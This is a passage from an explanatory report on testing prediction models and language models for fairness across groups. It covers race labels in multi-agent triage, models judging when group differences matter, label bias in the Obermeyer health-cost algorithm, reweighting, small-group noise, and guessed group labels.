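Wang, Wang and Yang also conclude that each model has some communication pattern that amplifies the gap, but the evidence for this is weak. The copies answer independently before they communicate, so the pattern cannot affect their first answers. Yet Mistral's gap in those first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 of a level across the four patterns, which must be chance. Most of the changes they attribute to communication are smaller than that variation.

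The recommended remedy gives each copy a different racial version of the patient and gives the final step a version without race. When all the copies could read one another's decisions, this reduced the gap between the copy that saw a Black patient and the copy that saw a White one by 67% to 94%. This gap measures disagreement within the team. The team's decision no longer depends on the patient's race, because every patient goes through the same set of versions. Leaving race out from the start also removes the gap, with about the same accuracy. A group-blind policy therefore works here for the explicit label, though other details in a record could still reveal a patient's race.

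### Can models tell the two kinds of task apart?

An author's identity can change whether a slur is harmful, and a person's sex can change what the law requires. Here the label adds information missing from the rest of the prompt, and hiding it causes mistakes. In the triage experiment, the researchers treated race as irrelevant once the symptoms were known, so they counted any effect of the label as an error. A general-purpose model gets both kinds of question, often in the same conversation, and has to determine whether the label is relevant to each one.

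Smaller models are bad at judging when group differences matter unless they are specially trained. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B whether answering a question correctly required recognising a difference between groups. This was true of 50.2% of the questions, but the model answered yes 88.6% of the time, apparently not counting the 26.8% of responses that were refusals or otherwise unusable. It was right on only 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment.

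Training on explained examples raised that figure to about 72% and overall accuracy from 39.0% to about 68%. It also made the explanations more harmful in 435 of 1,624 test cases, for example by adding a stereotype to a correct answer. Further training on safer explanations reduced this to 119 cases. The cases used for this further training came from the test set, so the reduction may be smaller on new questions.

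Newer and larger models also perform poorly. In the first step of Zhang and colleagues' test, half of the questions in each task called for recognising a difference. GPT-5.6-Luna chose that principle for 96.7% of the occupation questions but only 10.6% of the questions about cultural practices. Kimi-K2.6, another 2026 model, chose it for 37.7% of the occupation questions and 0.05% of the cultural ones. Both models seem to have responded more to the topic than to the details of each question.

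A model's judgement of relevance can also depend on details unrelated to the case, such as the gender the model is told to adopt. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes an experiment in which models judged whether a patient's gender was relevant. Llama-3.1-8B called it relevant in none of the neurology cases when told to act as a woman, in 33.3% when told to act as a man, and in 50% when given no gender. GPT-4.1 called it relevant in 16.7% of them in all three conditions.

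*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes making this judgement a separate step. A language model checks whether removing each demographic term from a question would change the information needed for a correct answer. If not, it hides the term and rewrites the question before answering. This would keep a person's sex in a question about military service and remove their race from one about arithmetic. But the method relies on a model to decide which terms matter, and GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6 often got that decision wrong.

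## What can testing by group show, and when does it mislead?

Measuring an error gap requires knowing which group each test case belongs to. The screening model flagged 280 of 400 sick people, with a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 40% in group B. Without group labels, the hospital would know only the total. The same total could come from a model that catches 70% of the sick people in each group, or from one that catches 280 of the 300 in group A and none of the 100 in group B.

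Using group labels only to test a model changes nobody's prediction, so it avoids the objection that people with the same record would get different decisions, which applies when the model itself is given the labels. Testing also needs labels for only a sample of people, while a group-aware model needs one from everyone it serves. But error gaps can mislead, because they can be large in a good model and absent from a harmful one.

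Whether testing by group reveals a gap can depend on the measure. *seeBias* (2025) describes a score that predicts whether patients whose hearts have stopped will regain a pulse, based on 58,648 people who received resuscitation and went to hospital by ambulance. Sensitivity and the false positive rate differed little by race. But predictions of recovery were right less often for Black patients, and predictions of no recovery less often for Asian patients. The paper suggests that more data from under-represented groups may help. But if recovery rates differ between the groups, Chouldechova's equation implies that equal error rates will produce unequal predictive values no matter how much data the developers collect.

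### Why a good model can have unequal results

Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited, representative data, will usually perform better in some groups than in others. Which performance measures should match across groups depends on how the groups differ: in their inputs (covariate shift), base rates (label shift), risk at the same inputs (outcome shift) or how the disease appears (presentation shift).

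| | What should match across groups, best blind model | What should match across groups, best aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration, and every measure once the groups have the same mix of inputs | The same |
| Label shift | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration |
| Outcome or presentation shift | None of these | Calibration |

None of these cases guarantees equal accuracy unless the tester first adjusts for differences between the groups. Unequal sensitivity in a group-aware model is therefore weak evidence that the model is defective. Unequal calibration is stronger evidence, because the best group-aware model would not have it.

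The reweighting used to test for conditional independence can also show whether different inputs explain a gap. To compare group B with the whole population, the tester gives each person the weight

w = P(A = B | X),

which is the share of people with the same inputs who belong to group B. The weighted population then has group B's mix of inputs. Consider again the useful test, where the model flags everyone who tests positive and is wrong about 10% of positives and 40% of negatives. Each group has 1,000 patients.

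| | Group A | Group B | Everyone, reweighted to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Negative tests | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Error rate | 16% | 34% | 34% |

Of the 1,000 positives, 20% belong to group B, so each positive gets a weight of 0.2. Each negative gets a weight of 0.8. The reweighted error rate equals group B's own, so the mix of test results explains the whole 18-point gap.

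Now suppose the model is wrong about 45% of the negatives in group B, instead of 40%. Group B's error rate rises to 38%, but the reweighted rate for everyone also rises, to 37.2%, because most of the negatives are in group B. The difference is only 0.8 points. Reweighting group A alone to match group B gives 34%, a difference of 4 points. That is easier to interpret, but each negative in group A now has a weight of 4. If group A had only a few such patients, the result would depend mostly on them. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to reweight the whole population because no weight can then exceed 1.

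A bad model can also pass this test. For example, a model that flagged nobody would be wrong about 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and reweighting would explain that gap too.

Pfohl and colleagues also applied the method to the performance gaps in their two census tasks. The income data covered 950,197 people, and the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20.0% among Hispanic people to 50.4% among White people. The insurance data covered 729,432 people on low incomes, and the share with public insurance ranged from 28.6% among Asian people to 50.7% among Black people. Differences in inputs explained much more of the gaps in the income task than in the insurance task, which fits the finding that the group label helped more with insurance.

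### When risks are spread differently

Error rates also depend on how far people's risks lie from the cut-off. In the following invented example, the two groups have the same base rate, and the model predicts everyone's true risk exactly. It flags people whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 500 people at 20% | 500 people at 5% |
| Higher-risk half | 500 people at 60% | 500 people at 75% |
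| Sick people | 400 | 400 |
| Sick people flagged | 300 | 375 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 94% |
| Specificity | 67% | 79% |

The model treats people with equal risk equally and flags half of each group, but its sensitivity differs by 19 points between the groups. Group B's risks are further from the cut-off, so its sick and healthy members are easier to tell apart. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because error rates depend on everyone on either side of the cut-off, not just the people near it. The unequal treatment that Biswas and colleagues measure is zero here, and closing the gap with separate cut-offs would introduce it.

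The gap may still matter. Perhaps group A's risks are close to the cut-off because the hospital's tests are less informative for that group, in which case the hospital needs a better test.

Biswas and colleagues recommend making predictions as accurate as possible within each group, and they prove that higher accuracy tends to reduce this kind of unequal treatment. They set two conditions. People must be able to record the outcome objectively, and the data must represent everyone the model will serve. A lender's records fail the second condition because they show repayment only for people who got a loan.

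### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A model can pass a test by group because the test uses the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm did not receive race as an input. It was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much patients' care would cost.

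Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were roughly calibrated for cost in both groups, so testing them against cost would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. They estimated that removing the difference in health at equal scores would raise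 the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data without using race, changing the predicted outcome made a large difference. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement did not make up for a poor choice of outcome. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores.

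### How a group label can reproduce the bias

When the recorded outcome is biased, a group label can help a model reproduce the bias. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and, among people with the same inputs, 60% of each group are sick. Doctors record every case in group A but miss a quarter of the cases in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 60% | 60% |
| Risk according to the records | 60% | 45% |
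| Risk from the blind model | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Risk from the aware model | 60% | 45% |

The blind model spreads the error over both groups, while the aware model puts all of it on group B. With a cut-off of 50%, the blind model flags everyone with these inputs and the aware model flags only group A. But the aware model would do better in a test against the records, where it looks perfectly calibrated in both groups. The blind model would appear to overestimate group B's risk, although it actually underestimates it.

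Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z an extra input and X the other inputs. If

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)

have opposite signs, a model trained on Y′ generally predicts Y better without Z. The covariance is positive when the outcome becomes more common as Z rises, and negative when it becomes rarer. The theorem requires predictions to be linear in Z, which is always true of a label with only two groups. It also covers the example above, where the group makes no difference to the true outcome but does affect the recorded one.

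This seems to conflict with Rambachan and colleagues' theorem, which favours using every input even when the recorded outcome is biased. But their planner corrects for the bias afterwards, while Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a developer who uses the predictions as they are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra inputs generally help if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

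They tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their patients' records. They trained two models to predict cost, one using only current health and the other also using race, sex, age and past costs. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Since the larger model added several inputs, the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from adding race.

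Withholding the label does not prevent the problem if the model can recognise the group from other inputs. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, using 11 combinations of medical dataset and group. They relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on the original data.

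How well a network could recognise the group varied widely. The AUROC was 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina and 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the false diagnoses caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell further in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. (In the chest X-rays with the most recognisable sex difference, accuracy fell significantly for both.)

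Jones and colleagues point out that if a model cannot distinguish the groups, bias in one group's records can make predictions worse for everyone. A tester who looked only for gaps between groups would find none and miss the harm.

### Setting a cut-off on biased records

Errors in the test data can cause further problems when developers use those data to choose a cut-off. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used 192,090 mammograms to study models that identify dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the scanner, a context label, and a network could tell the groups apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four tissue categories as not dense. They repeated this with a random third of all images.

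They always set the cut-off to give an overall false positive rate of 10%. The table shows sensitivity in the mislabelled group.

| Mislabelled group | No mislabelling | Mislabelled training data, correct labels for the cut-off | Mislabelled training data, wrong labels for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (89.0% of images) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE (8.3%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm (2.7%) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
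| Random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The fall to 51.8% probably happened because the records listed many dense images as not dense. Each of these that the model correctly flagged counted as a false positive, so the cut-off had to rise to keep the false positive rate at 10%. Setting the cut-off with correct labels prevented nearly all the damage for the largest group. It helped the two smaller manufacturers much less, because the larger group mostly determined the shared cut-off.

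A hospital could therefore gain a lot by having experts recheck a sample of cases before setting the cut-off. The groups here are scanner makers, but similar errors could affect groups of patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

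### Random errors and missing people

Errors in recorded outcomes can create an apparent gap between groups even when they are equally common in every group. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, and 5% of all recorded outcomes are wrong at random. In a group with a base rate of 30%, most people recorded as sick are sick, and the measured sensitivity is 72%. In a group with a base rate of 5%, half the people recorded as sick are healthy, and the measured sensitivity is 45%. Testing by group would therefore show a 27-point gap in sensitivity where none exists.

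Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested how such errors affect measured calibration. They left the models unchanged and randomly reversed up to 30% of the outcomes in the test data. In all six tasks, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. In the income prediction task, reversing 10% of the outcomes changed it by at least 20%.

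People missing from the records are a harder problem. Pfohl and colleagues simulated records that include 80% of the healthy people in each group but only 50% of the sick people in one group and 25% in the other. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of people with the same inputs are sick. The risk calculated from these records would be 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A group-aware model would learn this false difference and would look well calibrated in any test on the same records. A tester could discover the error only with outside information about who is missing.

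### Small groups and broad categories

A measured gap can also be due to chance. If a model is right about 40 of 50 people in a group, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%. If only 10 of the 50 are sick and the model finds 8 of them, the interval for sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. With 400 right out of 500, the interval for accuracy narrows to between 76% and 83%. Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 26 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 74%.

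Merging small groups is the simplest way to get larger ones, but it can hide real gaps. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied about 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They divided four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) into 26 narrower ones, such as Chinese, Cape Verdean, Cuban and Brazilian, and measured how well models predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within three days.

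The researchers made 12 comparisons, using four measures for each outcome. In 9 of them, performance varied more between the narrower groups within a broad group than between the four broad groups. Those 9 results held when the researchers shrank the broad groups to a size similar to the narrower ones, so the noise that comes with small groups doesn't alone explain them.

One cause was that outcomes were more common in some of the narrower groups than in others. For example, Brazilian patients were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of their admissions but raised fewer false alarms. The relationship between inputs and outcomes also varied. In three of the four broad groups, the link between the urgency rating nurses gave on arrival and death or intensive care differed across the narrower groups. As Movva and colleagues note, adding a constant for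 each narrower group would therefore not remove all the gaps.

The data come from one hospital, and only about 20% of patients reported a narrower group. The smallest of these groups, Cuban patients, had 779 visits. At the average rate of about 6%, roughly 47 of those visits would have ended in death or intensive care, so an estimate of sensitivity would be about as uncertain as the accuracy figure for 50 people. It still makes sense to record narrow categories, because a tester can merge them later but cannot split a broad one.

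### Testing with guessed group labels

If nobody has recorded the group, a tester can guess it from other information. This needs no change to the model, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose group A has 900 members and an error rate of 10%, and group B has 100 members and an error rate of 20%. If the tester assigns 10% of each group to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured error rates are about 10% for A and 15% for B. The gap then appears to be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

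| | Guessed to be in A | Guessed to be in B |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 810 | 90 |
| Members of B | 10 | 90 |
| Measured error rate | 10.1% | 15.0% |

The guesses are 90% accurate, but half of the people in the guessed group B belong to group A, so the measured gap is only 4.9 points instead of 10. If a and b are the shares of each guessed group that truly belong there,

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

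Here, a is 98.8% and b is 50%. A tester who knows these shares, for example from a sample of people who have stated their group, can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by a − b, which is 0.488.

The correction assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, which may not be true. If the tester guesses race from addresses, the people guessed to be in group B will mostly live in segregated neighbourhoods. If the model works worst there, the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

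Some datasets contain guessed group labels, which users may overlook. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) combines court records with a national survey in which people stated their own race and ethnicity. In the court records, the database's creator estimated who was of Hispanic descent, and it is unclear whether defendants stated their own race. An apparent difference between the two sources could therefore come partly from how they assign people to groups.

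### Comparing models with and without the label

A developer deciding whether to add a group label could test both versions as follows:

1. Choose the outcome, the cut-off and the error measures before seeing any results. Have experts recheck a sample of recorded outcomes in each group.
2. Train both models on the same data with the same settings. Repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same model can also differ.
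3. Test both models on the same new cases. For each group, report the number of people, the number with the outcome, the calibration, the sensitivity, the specificity and the predictive values, with confidence intervals.
4. Count the people in each group about whom the models disagree.
5. Reweight the cases to see how much of any remaining gap comes from different inputs.
6. Repeat the comparison with the rechecked outcomes, and with narrower groups where there are enough people.

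As with the intensive-care predictions, the number of disagreements shows how large a change chance alone could produce.

The sixth step can reverse the conclusion. If the aware model does better on the recorded outcomes but worse on the rechecked ones, it has probably learned the bias in the records.
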